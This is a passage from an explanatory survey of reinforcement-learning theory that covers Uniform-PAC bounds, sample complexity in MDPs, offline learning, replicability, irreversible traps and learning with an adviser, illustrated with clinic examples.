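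A Uniform-PAC bound does imply a regret bound. A round with a shortfall of 0.3 counts towards N(ε) for every ε from 0 up to 0.3, so integrating over ε recovers the shortfall. Adding up the rounds gives the total regret, and since no more than T of them can count for any ε,

Regret(T) ≤ ∫₀¹ min{T, F(ε, δ)} dε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version of this formula to connect the two kinds of guarantee.

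If F(ε, δ) = 100/ε² and T = 1,000,000, the minimum is T for ε below 0.01, which contributes 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. Larger ε contribute the integral of 100/ε² from 0.01 to 1, which is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900. The regret is therefore at most 19,900, or about 0.02 per round. With C in place of 100, the bound is 2√(CT) − C when T is at least C, so it grows like √T.

If F is the same but the guarantee holds only for ε = 0.05, 40,000 rounds could have a shortfall of 1 and the other 960,000 a shortfall of 0.05. The bound on the total shortfall is then 88,000, and it rises by 0.05 with each further round.

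### Confidence intervals that never expire

An agent that never stops learning needs margins of error that hold for every sample size, but the margins in many PAC algorithms hold only for a limited number of samples. If the agent keeps using a margin proportional to 1/√n after n samples, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sample average will eventually differ from the true mean by more than that margin. Disabling the stopping rule of such an algorithm therefore doesn't make it Uniform-PAC.

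Many algorithms designed for low regret add a margin to each action's average reward and choose the action with the highest total. The margin is proportional to √(ln T/n), where T is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. If the agent stops trying an action, n stays the same while T grows, so the margin widens until the agent tries the action again. The agent therefore returns to bad actions infinitely often, which rules out a finite bound on N(ε).

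A margin that depends only on n avoids this. We can get one by allowing a failure probability proportional to δ/n² for the n-th sample, as in successive elimination. The margin then shrinks like √(ln n/n), which is fast enough for Uniform-PAC. Dann and colleagues use a margin that shrinks like √(ln ln n/n), the fastest rate possible for an interval that has to hold at every sample size. Between a thousand and a million samples, ln n doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while ln ln n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6.

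They tested their algorithm, UBEV, on randomly generated problems with ten steps, three actions and up to 200 states. It learned much faster than an algorithm that differed essentially only in its margins. For three older PAC algorithms, they had to divide the prescribed waiting times between updates by a thousand or a million, because otherwise these algorithms would not have changed their policy once in 10 million runs, even with only five states. A PAC bound can therefore be a poor prediction of how fast an algorithm learns in practice.

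### Informative actions that pay badly

Uniform-PAC ensures low regret and a limited number of bad rounds, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best action as quickly as possible. The fastest way to find it may be to try actions with low payoffs, such as the one described earlier that has zero payoff but reveals the payoff of every other action. These losses count toward both regret and N(ε), but they don't affect a PAC guarantee for the final decision.

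Brukhim and colleagues prove that the conflict between finding the best action and keeping regret low can be unavoidable. In their construction, one group of actions yields about half as much reward as the best action, and small differences among the rewards in that group reveal which action is best. Finding the exact best action with a failure probability of 1/4 takes between d and 80d trials, where d is a number chosen in the construction. Any algorithm that does this within T trials has an expected regret of at least d/128 in some environment. Another algorithm keeps its regret below 8√(2T ln T) in every environment, which is much smaller than d/128 when d is large and T is of the same order as d.

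With T = 80d, the two bounds prove a conflict only when d is above about 4.5 billion, so the result doesn't show that a typical clinic faces a serious trade-off.

### What happens in the runs that fail

With δ = 0.05, a PAC guarantee places no limit on how badly the agent does in up to one run in 20. Sukenik and Merlis point out that the agent may make bad decisions forever in these runs, and that Uniform-PAC also allows this. They propose limiting the expected value of N(ε) over all runs. If this expectation is finite, then with probability 1, N(ε) is finite and the agent's shortfall eventually stays at or below ε. If the expectation is finite for every ε, the shortfall converges to zero with probability 1.

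This requirement seems to contradict an earlier theorem. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that always grows more slowly than T. Suppose treatment A has a recovery rate of 55% and treatment B 50%. A finite PAC bound for a small ε means that, in most runs, the agent tries B only a limited number of times. If B's rate were 60% instead, there would still be some chance that B does as badly in those trials as a 50% treatment would, and the agent never tries it again. Regret grows in proportion to T in these runs, so expected regret does too.

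Sukenik and Merlis noticed that the proof covers only agents that don't randomise. A randomising agent can keep trying B with a small probability. If B is 0.05 worse than A and the agent chooses it 10% of the time, the policy's expected shortfall is 0.005. This is below ε = 0.01, so none of these rounds counts as a mistake, yet the agent keeps collecting evidence about B indefinitely.

When the agent knows ε, it can begin with successive elimination and then choose the action with the best average payoff, except in a fraction ε/4 of rounds, when it picks an action at random. When it doesn't know ε, it can use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action's payoff given the data so far and chooses the action with the highest draw. In both cases, the expected number of bad rounds grows like 1/ε² in the worst environment, up to logarithmic factors.

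In any one environment, however, knowing ε helps the agent a great deal. Each time ε becomes ten times smaller, the bound on the expected number of bad rounds rises by a fixed amount if the agent knows ε, while the number itself grows roughly tenfold if it doesn't.

The new measure is lenient in one respect, because it counts the average shortfall of a randomised policy and not the shortfall of each action. With two treatments and ε = 0.05, the first algorithm would keep giving the worse treatment to at least 0.6% of patients forever, and those rounds would not count as bad. The measure also controls rare failures less tightly. By Markov's inequality, a bound on the expected value of N(ε) implies a PAC bound, but that bound grows like 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ).

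### Knowing how good the current policy is

Uniform-PAC limits the number of bad rounds but not when they happen, so the agent could choose a terrible policy in its millionth round. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* prevents this by requiring the shortfall in every round t to stay below a limit that shrinks over time, at best like 1/√t. Successive elimination achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, because it never returns to an action it has dropped. Algorithms that choose the action with the highest average plus margin can't achieve it, even though some of them are Uniform-PAC.

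The clinic may still want to know how good its present policy is before it treats the next patient, but it can't observe the shortfall directly. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that before each episode, meaning one complete run of a policy, the algorithm report a range for the policy's expected utility and an upper limit on its shortfall. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the reports are correct throughout the agent's life.

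For example, suppose the clinic chooses the treatment with the highest average plus margin. If this treatment has an average recovery rate of 70% and a margin of 6 percentage points, its true rate is at least 64%. No other treatment has an upper limit above 76%, so the best possible rate is at most 76%. The certificate is the difference between these bounds, 0.12. As the clinic collects data, the margin shrinks and so does the certificate.

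An algorithm could satisfy this part of the definition by always reporting a limit of 1, so the definition also restricts either the sum of the certificates or the number of times they can exceed any given ε. The second restriction is stronger and implies both a Uniform-PAC bound and a regret bound. If the problem is the same in every episode, it also lets the agent stop learning once a certificate falls to ε and keep the corresponding policy.

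Certificates are more useful when episodes differ, as when patients have different medical histories. A policy may be reliable for common cases and poor for rare ones, and a doctor can take over whenever the certificate is too large. Dann and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 4 million episodes, in which the mix of cases changed abruptly halfway through. The true shortfall and the certificates both jumped. Their correlation was 0.94, although the algorithm never observed the true shortfall.

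The simulated change affected which cases arrived but not how they responded to the agent's actions. If the responses change, a certificate calculated from old data can be too small, because the calculation assumes they stay the same. Certificates also concern a policy's average result, so a small one doesn't rule out a bad outcome for a particular patient. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the desired tolerance. This is sensible if the environment belongs to the model class, but the certificate can't confirm that it does.

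## Environments in which decisions take many steps

A clinic that treats a long illness sees each patient every month, and each month's treatment affects both how the patient feels now and their condition at the next visit. The clinic therefore has to choose a whole policy, and one data point is a patient's complete course of treatment. Even a small problem has far too many policies to handle each one as a separate action in a bandit problem. Learning is feasible only because different policies share most of their parts.

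### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next state is s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a), which depends on the step h, the current state s and the action a, but not on anything earlier. A policy gives an action for every state at every step. Its value is the expected total reward over an episode, which lies between 0 and H.

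Suppose a patient is either well or ill each month. A month when the patient is well earns 1, and a well patient stays well the next month with probability 0.9 whatever the clinic does. For an ill patient, the clinic can choose a gentle treatment, which earns 0.3 that month and gives a 0.2 probability of being well the next, or surgery, which earns 0 that month and gives a 0.8 probability. In the last month the gentle treatment is better, because recovery would come too late to earn anything. With two months left surgery is better, because it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, while the gentle treatment is worth 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74.

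The same backward calculation works for any MDP whose probabilities the agent knows. If V_h(s) is the highest expected reward from step h onwards, starting in state s, then

V_h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is zero after the last step.

Suppose a clinic has 10 states, 4 treatments and 10 monthly visits, and accepts a shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 10, the same 5% as in the earlier examples. A policy chooses one of 4 treatments for each of the 100 combinations of state and month, so there are 4^100 policies, or about 10^60. But the environment has only S²AH = 4,000 transition probabilities, and a clinic that knew them could calculate the value of any policy without trying it.

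### Planning in an estimated model

The model-based method estimates each transition probability as the share of trials in which that transition happened, then runs the backward calculation on the estimates. An agent with a simulator can sample every state-action pair equally often. RL Theory's *Sample complexity in finite MDPs* explains that planning in the estimated model then gives a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in S, A and H.

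The proof uses the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's value in the estimated model can be from its true value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a version of it by unrolling the equation for the policy's value one step at a time. The total error is the expected sum of the one-step errors along the path the policy takes in the true environment.

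Suppose the rewards are known and the estimated probability of any set of next states is off by at most η. An error at step h can then change the predicted value by at most η times the reward still available, which is at most H − h. Adding this up over the steps gives

error ≤ η H(H − 1)/2,

or 45η for ten steps. The estimated model may undervalue the best policy by this much and overvalue another by as much, so the shortfall is at most 90η. For ε = 0.5, η has to be at most 1/180, or about 0.0056.

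The bound grows with the square of the horizon, and the actual error can grow that fast too. Suppose well patients have a 2% chance each month of falling permanently ill, but the clinic estimates 1%. Over ten months, the model predicts 9.56 well months instead of the true 9.15, an error of 0.42 before rounding. Over 20 months, the error is 1.59, almost four times as large.

The growth can't continue forever. Over 1,000 months, the model predicts about 100 well months instead of 50, but the bound allows an error of 4,995 months, which is more than the total number of months. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute this looseness to standard proofs overestimating how errors in the probabilities compound. Their tight bound grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

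Rewards here are discounted, as in much of the literature. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon.

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a sample size that meets the requirement on η. For η = 1/180 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the clinic would need about 258,000 simulated samples for each of its 400 combinations of state, treatment and month, or 103 million in all.

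### Getting the agent to visit what it hasn't seen

An agent without a simulator has to reach a state before it can learn about it. If it always follows the policy that looks best so far, it may never find a better one. Choosing some actions at random helps, but sometimes far too slowly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a chain of states with a reward at the end, where in each state every action but one sends the agent back to the start. With ten states and four actions, an agent that acts at random gets through the chain about once in a million attempts.

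*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an algorithm that needs only polynomially many steps to achieve near-optimal return in any MDP. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its transitions and reward accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often. In a known state, it plans with a partial model that keeps the known states and merges all the others into a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave.

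Their main lemma is that from a known state, the agent can either exploit or explore. The best policy's value comes from runs that stay among known states and runs that leave them. If the runs that stay account for all but 0.5 of that value, some policy in the partial model is already good enough. Otherwise the runs that leave contribute at least 0.5. Since no run can earn more than 10, the best policy leaves the known states with probability at least 5%, so the agent can find a policy that reaches an unknown state at least that often. The agent computes one policy for reward and another for escape, and follows the first if it is good enough and the second otherwise. Each escape adds data about an unknown state, and there are only S states to learn.

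A polynomial bound can still be very large. A state becomes known after a number of trials of each action proportional to (STG/ε)⁴, where T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead and G is the largest total reward. For the clinic, that is 16 trillion trials of each action, ignoring constant factors.

R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced as a simpler and more general algorithm, needs only one plan. The agent initially assumes that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, and it replaces this assumption with data as they come in. It follows the best policy in the resulting model. If that policy leads somewhere unfamiliar, the agent learns something. Otherwise, the policy's predicted value is roughly accurate, and since the model overestimates everything unfamiliar, no other policy can be much better.

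This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, the same principle as adding a margin to each action's average in a bandit problem. In the chain, the agent assumes that every untried action could lead to the reward, so it goes back to try each one. If the transitions aren't random, one trial of each action is enough, and the agent finds the reward within 220 steps.

### Counting the bad steps

E³ eventually stops and returns a final policy when rewards are discounted, but R-MAX never stops, so a guarantee for R-MAX has to cover everything the agent does. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) measures the performance of such an agent by counting the steps at which its expected future reward is more than ε below the best possible. This number is an early form of the count N(ε) in the last section. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009)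 calls an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

The agent's performance is always compared with the best it can do from its current state. After an irreversible action that ruins its prospects, the agent therefore meets this standard easily.

For R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues prove a bound of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) bad steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Delayed Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state without building a model, has a bound of SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). This bound has one fewer factor of S because the algorithm estimates only SA values instead of S²A probabilities, but it grows faster as the tolerance shrinks or the horizon lengthens. With 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.5 and an effective horizon of 10, the bounds are 3.2 billion for R-MAX and 64 billion for Delayed Q-learning.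 At this tolerance and horizon, Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only above 200 states.

The lower bound, (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ), gives only about 850 for the same problem. Part of this gap exists because the lower bound omits the horizon to keep the proof simple.

### The current rate

For problems with a fixed horizon, upper and lower bounds now agree up to constants and logarithms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimistic model-based algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

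SAH³/ε²

episodes. For the clinic this is 10 × 4 × 1,000/0.25, or 160,000 patients.

A simple environment shows where this number comes from. Suppose the clinic gives each patient one decisive treatment, in a month and a condition of its choosing, after which the patient is permanently well or permanently ill. The chance of recovery is 50% for every combination of condition, treatment and month except one, for which it is 55%. Permanent recovery is worth up to 10, so the 5-point increase is worth up to 0.5. Detecting it takes on the order of (1/0.05)² = 400 patients per combination. Each patient tests only one of the 400 combinations, so the total is on the order of 400 × 400 = 160,000 patients.

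The agent needs much less data than the simulation lemma suggests, for two reasons. First, it only needs an accurate average of the next states' values, not an accurate probability for every set of next states, which reduces the data needed by a factor of S. Second, the random errors at different steps partly cancel, which reduces it by another factor of H.

Earlier algorithms achieved the same rate only for very small ε. The first of them, from 2017, has an extra term of S²AH³/ε, which adds 800,000 episodes in the clinic's case. Zhang and colleagues removed such terms, so their rate holds for every ε up to H. Their bound still contains the fifth power of a logarithm, which increases the requirement from 160,000 patients to about 15 trillion when δ = 0.05 and the constant is 1. The rate is therefore useful for predicting how the requirement grows, but for a clinic with a simulator, the crude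 calculation above, which needs 103 million samples, gives a better guarantee.

If the transition probabilities are the same every month, each visit provides evidence about all ten months. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, study this case with the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They obtain a sample size of order SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε, which doesn't depend on the horizon.

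The first term is the best possible and comes to 16,000 episodes for the clinic, with ε = 0.05 on the new scale, but the second comes to 128 billion. An older bound in the paper's comparison, which grows with the logarithm of H, is far better here, at about 55,000 episodes. The new result matters in theory because it shows that, for small enough ε, a long sequence of decisions needs no more data than a single decision in each state, up to logarithmic factors.

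### When states never repeat

All these rates assume that the agent returns to the same few states. If the clinic describes each patient by a full medical record, it may never see the same state twice. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a lower bound for an agent that has to match the best policy in a class Π, in an environment with a set of states X. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, some classes require on the order of

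min(A^H, |Π|, |X|A)/ε²

samples, even with a simulator. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) credits this result to Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

Each term corresponds to a strategy that nearly achieves it. The agent can try every policy in Π, which is practical if someone has already narrowed the choice to a short list. It can learn a table of transitions, which is best for the clinic with ten states, since |X|A is only 40. Or it can choose every action at random and estimate each policy's value from the runs that happen to agree with it. With 4 treatments and 10 months, a random run agrees with a given policy once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 times. The same runs can be used to evaluate every policy, so the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the size of Π.

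A tree shows why no method can avoid the minimum. If every sequence of treatments leads to its own state, the tree has 349,525 states in which the clinic must choose and 1,048,576 complete sequences. One sequence might give a slightly higher reward than the rest, and trying the others doesn't help to find it. This is a bandit problem with about a million unrelated actions, which takes about 419 million episodes at ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Each further month multiplies that number by four. In the clinic with ten states, going from 10 months to 11 raises the number of episodes by only a third.

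### Learning from a fixed log

Often the agent can't experiment and has only records of what others did. It can still estimate a model from them, but how much it learns depends on what those people chose. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for this case, in which error comes from both the model's inaccuracy on data like the log's and the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that produced the log. Because errors compound, some practical methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

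The usual measure of coverage compares how often a good policy takes each action in each state with how often the log contains it. The largest of these ratios is the concentrability coefficient, C. Suppose the best policy operates on a severely ill patient in the third month in 40% of its runs, but only 2% of the hospital's records contain such an operation. Then C is at least 20, and the hospital needs 20 times as many records to learn as much about this operation as it would by following the policy. If its doctors never operated in such cases, C is infinite. Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, because the records look the same whether the operation works or not.

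The log doesn't have to contain complete runs of the good policy, because the agent can combine steps from different patients' records. If doctors choose the policy's treatment half the time each month, only one record in 1,024 follows the policy for all ten months. But C is still only 2 if each condition is as common in the log as it would be under the policy.

Even when the data cover the best policy well, planning directly in the estimated model can fail, because a rarely tried action may look excellent by luck. Suppose 70% of 1,000 recorded patients recovered under treatment A, and all 3 recorded patients recovered under treatment B. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each treatment, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.043 for A and 0.784 for B. A pessimistic agent subtracts the margins, which leaves 0.657 for A and 0.216 for B, and chooses A. An optimistic agent would add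 them and choose B. Optimism makes sense when the agent can go on to test B and correct its mistake, but an agent with a fixed log can't run that test.

In a problem with many steps, the agent subtracts a margin at every step and picks the policy π̂ with the highest resulting value L. If all the margins are valid, every policy π satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ V(π) − 2B(π),

where V is the true value and B(π) is the expected sum of the margins along π's own path. The shortfall relative to the best policy therefore depends only on how well the log covers the states and actions that this policy would visit. The log can be useless everywhere else. If it covers the best policy badly, the agent still does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well, though that may not be very good.

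### Finding a policy that is good enough

A hospital may want only a policy that beats its current standard of care. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, study an agent that must find a policy with a value of at least a given threshold μ₀, or declare that none exists. An ordinary PAC algorithm doesn't fit this task because the agent would have to set ε to the difference between the best value V* and μ₀, and it doesn't know V*.

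Their algorithm first explores at a low confidence level until it finds a promising policy. It then runs that policy repeatedly to check its value at the required confidence level. If the check is inconclusive, the algorithm goes back to exploring with a larger budget. For bandits with a known best payoff, Mannor and Tsitsiklis similarly combined a quick search with a reliable test.

When a good enough policy exists, the δ-dependent part of the average number of episodes is of order H² ln(1/δ)/(V* − μ₀)². The number of states and actions doesn't appear because the final test involves only one policy. If the clinic's best policy is 0.5 above the threshold, making δ ten times smaller takes about 920 more patients, ignoring constant factors. The bound for the initial search doesn't depend on δ, but it exceeds 20 million patients for the clinic, so the saving in patients during the final test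 matters mainly when δ is extremely small.

Declaring that no policy reaches the threshold is harder, because a good policy might rely on any state and action the agent has rarely tried. Li and Cheung construct environments in which this takes at least on the order of HSA ln(1/δ)/(μ₀ − V*)² episodes, so the number of additional episodes needed for greater confidence grows with the number of states and actions. If V* equals μ₀ exactly, the average number of episodes is infinite, as it is for an agent that must decide which side of a coin is more likely when the coin is fair.

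In tests on two small chains with four states, two actions and eight steps, the algorithm needed far fewer episodes than a standard algorithm for finding a near-optimal policy, even though the standard algorithm was given the true value of V* − μ₀. The tests used thresholds that some policy could reach.

### Getting the same policy from repeated runs

Two hospitals that run the same algorithm on different patients may end up with different policies, both near-optimal. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues ask how far an algorithm can limit this variation. An algorithm is weakly k-list replicable if, with high probability, it returns a policy from a list of k policies that depends only on the environment. The strong version also limits the sequence of policies the algorithm tries while learning, which may matter in a clinical trial.

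Even for the coin bet, no agent can guarantee a list with a single policy for every p. An agent's probability of betting on heads changes continuously with p, so one that nearly always bets on tails when p = 0.4 and on heads when p = 0.6 must bet on each side half the time at some p in between.

Noise matters most when two actions are nearly tied, because it then determines which one looks better. Zhang and colleagues' planner avoids this by putting the actions in a fixed order and choosing the first whose estimated value is within r of the highest. If treatments A and B differ by 0.02, r is 0.1 and A comes first, the planner reliably chooses A, whichever looks better. Its choice can still be inconsistent if the true gap between some action and the best one is very close to r, so the planner draws r at random to make this unlikely. Different values of r can lead to different choices, but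 not many. In a single decision among K actions, the choice changes only when r passes one of the gaps, so there are at most K possible results.

With many steps, the algorithm also has to decide consistently which states are so hard to reach that they don't matter. The resulting lists have length of order S²AH² for the weak version and S³AH³ for the strong one. Ignoring constants, that is 40,000 and 4 million policies for the clinic, out of 10^60 possible ones. When ε and δ are both very small, no algorithm can guarantee a list shorter than order SAH.

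Consistency also takes more data. The weak version runs an ordinary PAC algorithm SH times, each time with an error tolerance proportional to εδ instead of ε. The number of episodes therefore grows polynomially in 1/δ, whereas for ordinary PAC algorithms it grows only with ln(1/δ).

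## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The episode counts in the last section assume that the environment resets after each episode. If surgery kills a patient, for example, the clinic can use what it has learned on the next one. An agent with only one continuous run cannot start over after such a mistake, so even a model class with two members can be unlearnable for it.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. In environment X, pressing button A gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and pressing button B gives a reward of 0 from then on. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. The agent gets no information about which environment it is in until it presses a button.

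Let q be the probability that the agent presses A. If utility is the average reward, the expected shortfall is 1 − q in X and q in Y. These add up to 1, so the expected shortfall is at least 1/2 in one of the environments. Tossing a coin gives an expected shortfall of 1/2 in both, which is the best possible worst case. For any error tolerance ε below 1, the failure probabilities in the two environments also add up to 1, so no rule can meet a PAC requirement with δ below 1/2.

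A single press identifies the environment with certainty, but by then the agent has made its only decision. If it could go back and press again, one data point would be enough. In the earlier example of a hospital that lost contact with some patients, by contrast, no amount of data would distinguish the environments.

Without any data, the rule "press A" learns the class that contains only X, and "press B" learns the class that contains only Y. But any class that contains both environments is unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

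Now suppose there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it determines which button is good. Either button then achieves the best expected utility, 1/2, so the shortfall is zero. Someone who thinks X and Y equally likely has the same prospects, yet the class with one environment is learnable and the class with two is not. Learnability therefore depends on whether the designer treats an uncertainty as chance within an environment or as ignorance about which environment the agent is in.

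*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls an action with irrevocable consequences, such as pressing the wrong button, a trap. Permanence alone doesn't make an agent do worse than the best policy. If every policy eventually leads to the same inescapable state, the best policy ends up there too.

### Learning within one lifetime

The same exposition gives a definition of learnability for an agent that is never reset, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also uses. With future rewards discounted by a factor of γ per round, as before, multiplying the total by 1 − γ keeps utility between 0 and 1. A class M is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount rate γ, such that for every environment E in M

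U*_γ(E) − U_γ(π_γ, E) → 0 as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about a longer future, and a fixed period of exploration takes up a smaller share of it. Ten rounds of exploration can reduce utility by at most 1 − γ^10 of the highest possible value, which is 9.6% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.9999. But with the two buttons, the first press determines every later reward, so one of the environments has a shortfall of at least 1/2 at every discount rate.

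This definition is stricter than a PAC guarantee because it counts everything the agent does from the first round, not just a final decision. It is also weaker, because the limit applies to each environment separately. In the earlier class, where only one of infinitely many actions gives a reward, an agent that tries the actions in order misses k − 1 rewards in environment k. Its shortfall is 1 − γ^(k−1), which tends to zero for every k as γ approaches 1. The class is therefore learnable in this sense, although no finite sample size meets the PAC requirement. If action 1,000 is the one that gives a reward, the shortfall is almost 1 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99999. An agent with a particular discount rate can't tell from the definition how large its shortfall might be.

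If a countable class is learnable, the policies with the lowest average shortfall under a prior learn it, as long as the prior gives every environment a positive probability. An environment with a prior probability of 0.01 contributes 0.01 times its shortfall to the average, so if the average is below 0.0001, the shortfall in that environment is below 0.01. More generally, if the average tends to zero, so does the shortfall in every environment.

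### Environments that allow recovery

A class of environments can be learnable even if the agent makes serious mistakes, as long as the agent can recover from them. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) work out how much recovery is enough. They look for a single policy that, with probability 1, achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of the class.

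In a value-stable environment, an agent can take k possibly bad actions, then find out what the environment is, and still catch up with an agent that has acted optimally from the start, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. It doesn't have to return to the same state, only to the same level of reward. The probability of falling further behind must also shrink fast enough, at a rate that doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

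For every countable class of value-stable environments, there is a policy that provably achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the data were the real one. From time to time it tests another environment where a higher average is possible, by acting optimally for that environment for a while. If the reward is lower than expected, it rejects that environment and returns to its previous behavior. Value-stability ensures that the share of total reward lost to these tests shrinks to zero.

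Any MDP with finitely many states is value-stable if the agent can get from every state to every other. Another value-stable environment is an infinite row of slot machines, where one action takes the agent back to the first machine and another moves it one machine along. An optimal policy can pass only about √k machines in k steps, so an agent that has wasted 10,000 steps can catch up in about 100 moves. The two-button environments are not value-stable, because after one wrong press the loss grows in every round.

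A class can be unlearnable even if recovery is always possible. In one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, action *a* always gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, action *b* always gives 0. In each of the others, *b* gives 2, but only once the agent has taken *a* at least a minimum number of times and has then taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. The minimum differs between environments and can be arbitrarily large.

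An agent that has taken a 1,000 times needs 1,001 rounds of b without reward to check for the higher reward. If it finds nothing, the minimum may be larger, so it has to check again later, which takes proportionally more rounds. If the first environment is the real one, each check lowers the average reward to about 1/2, when always choosing a would have given 1. If the agent stops checking, it fails in some other environment.

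The restriction to countable classes also matters. Predicting a fixed sequence of symbols involves no traps, since the predictions don't affect what comes next, but for every deterministic predictor there is some sequence on which it is always wrong. Even for countable classes, the theorem gives no sample size, because it concerns a long-run average, which a million wasted rounds would not change.

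### Counting errors after the damage is done

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give finite bounds on the number of errors that hold even when the class contains traps. Their basic case is a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the real one. The agent is optimistic, like R-MAX. It picks the environment that allows the highest reward, follows the best policy for it, and drops it as soon as an observation contradicts it. As in the PAC-MDP count, an error is a round from which the agent's future reward will be more than ε below the best still possible.

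The number of errors grows at most in proportion to the number of environments. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, rewards more than 299 rounds away make up less than 5% of the discounted total. If the chosen environment predicts the next 299 rounds correctly, the agent gets almost all the reward predicted, and that prediction is at least as high as the best total achievable in the real environment. So an error can occur only if a contradiction follows within 299 rounds. With 100 environments there are at most 99 contradictions, and therefore at most 29,601 errors.

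The bound on errors is much smaller when a few laws generate the environments. Each law predicts only some features of what the agent observes. Suppose there are 20 features, with two candidate laws for each. These 40 laws generate about a million environments, but only 20 of the laws are false, and each contradiction eliminates at least one of them. The same argument then allows at most 5,980 errors instead of 314 million. For classes with random environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove only that the agent eventually does nearly as well as possible.

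Like the guarantee for R-MAX, these bounds don't ensure a good outcome, because they don't count opportunities the agent has already lost. In the two-button class, an agent that presses the wrong button makes only one error. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could likewise avoid all further errors by destroying itself. Their bounds are directly meaningful only if the best achievable value is the same after every possible history.

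They suggest that an agent in a more dangerous environment could start out pessimistic, ruling out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment of its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. This may exclude the best action. In the example with the two buttons, it excludes both, so the agent still has no way to choose between them.

Optimism can also be a mistake when a choice is final. Suppose one option gives a reward between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0.2 and 0.85. Sunehag and Hutter argue that an agent can rationally choose the second because it might turn out to be better. If every value in each range is equally likely, the first option gives 0.75 on average and the second 0.525. An agent that chooses the second gives up an average of 0.225 for information it can't use if it can't choose again.

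### Ways around the problem

Most learning theory relies on assumptions that rule out traps. One such assumption excludes irreversible environments from the model class, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the environments where a mistake is worst. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

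Another approach is to reset the agent or train it in a simulator. Resets make the two-button class learnable in one trial, but in a clinic that trial could harm a patient. A simulator avoids this harm only if its builders already know what the dangerous actions do. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the real world that its training didn't cover.

The designer can also tell the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic, or give it a policy known to be safe, if anyone has that knowledge. Otherwise the agent can aim for good average performance under a prior. An agent that gives X a probability of 90% presses A and has an average shortfall of 0.1, but it loses everything if Y is the real environment.

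### Asking an adviser

If an agent can ask someone who knows the right button, it needs to ask only once. In larger problems it must also decide when to ask, because an agent that asks in every round never becomes self-sufficient.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced, lets the agent occasionally delegate an action to an adviser. She proved a regret bound that holds without resets, even if the environment has traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* shows that the adviser only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. The agent can therefore outperform its adviser. For example, if a doctor picks at random among several safe treatments, the agent can learn from the doctor which ones are safe and then find the best by trying them.

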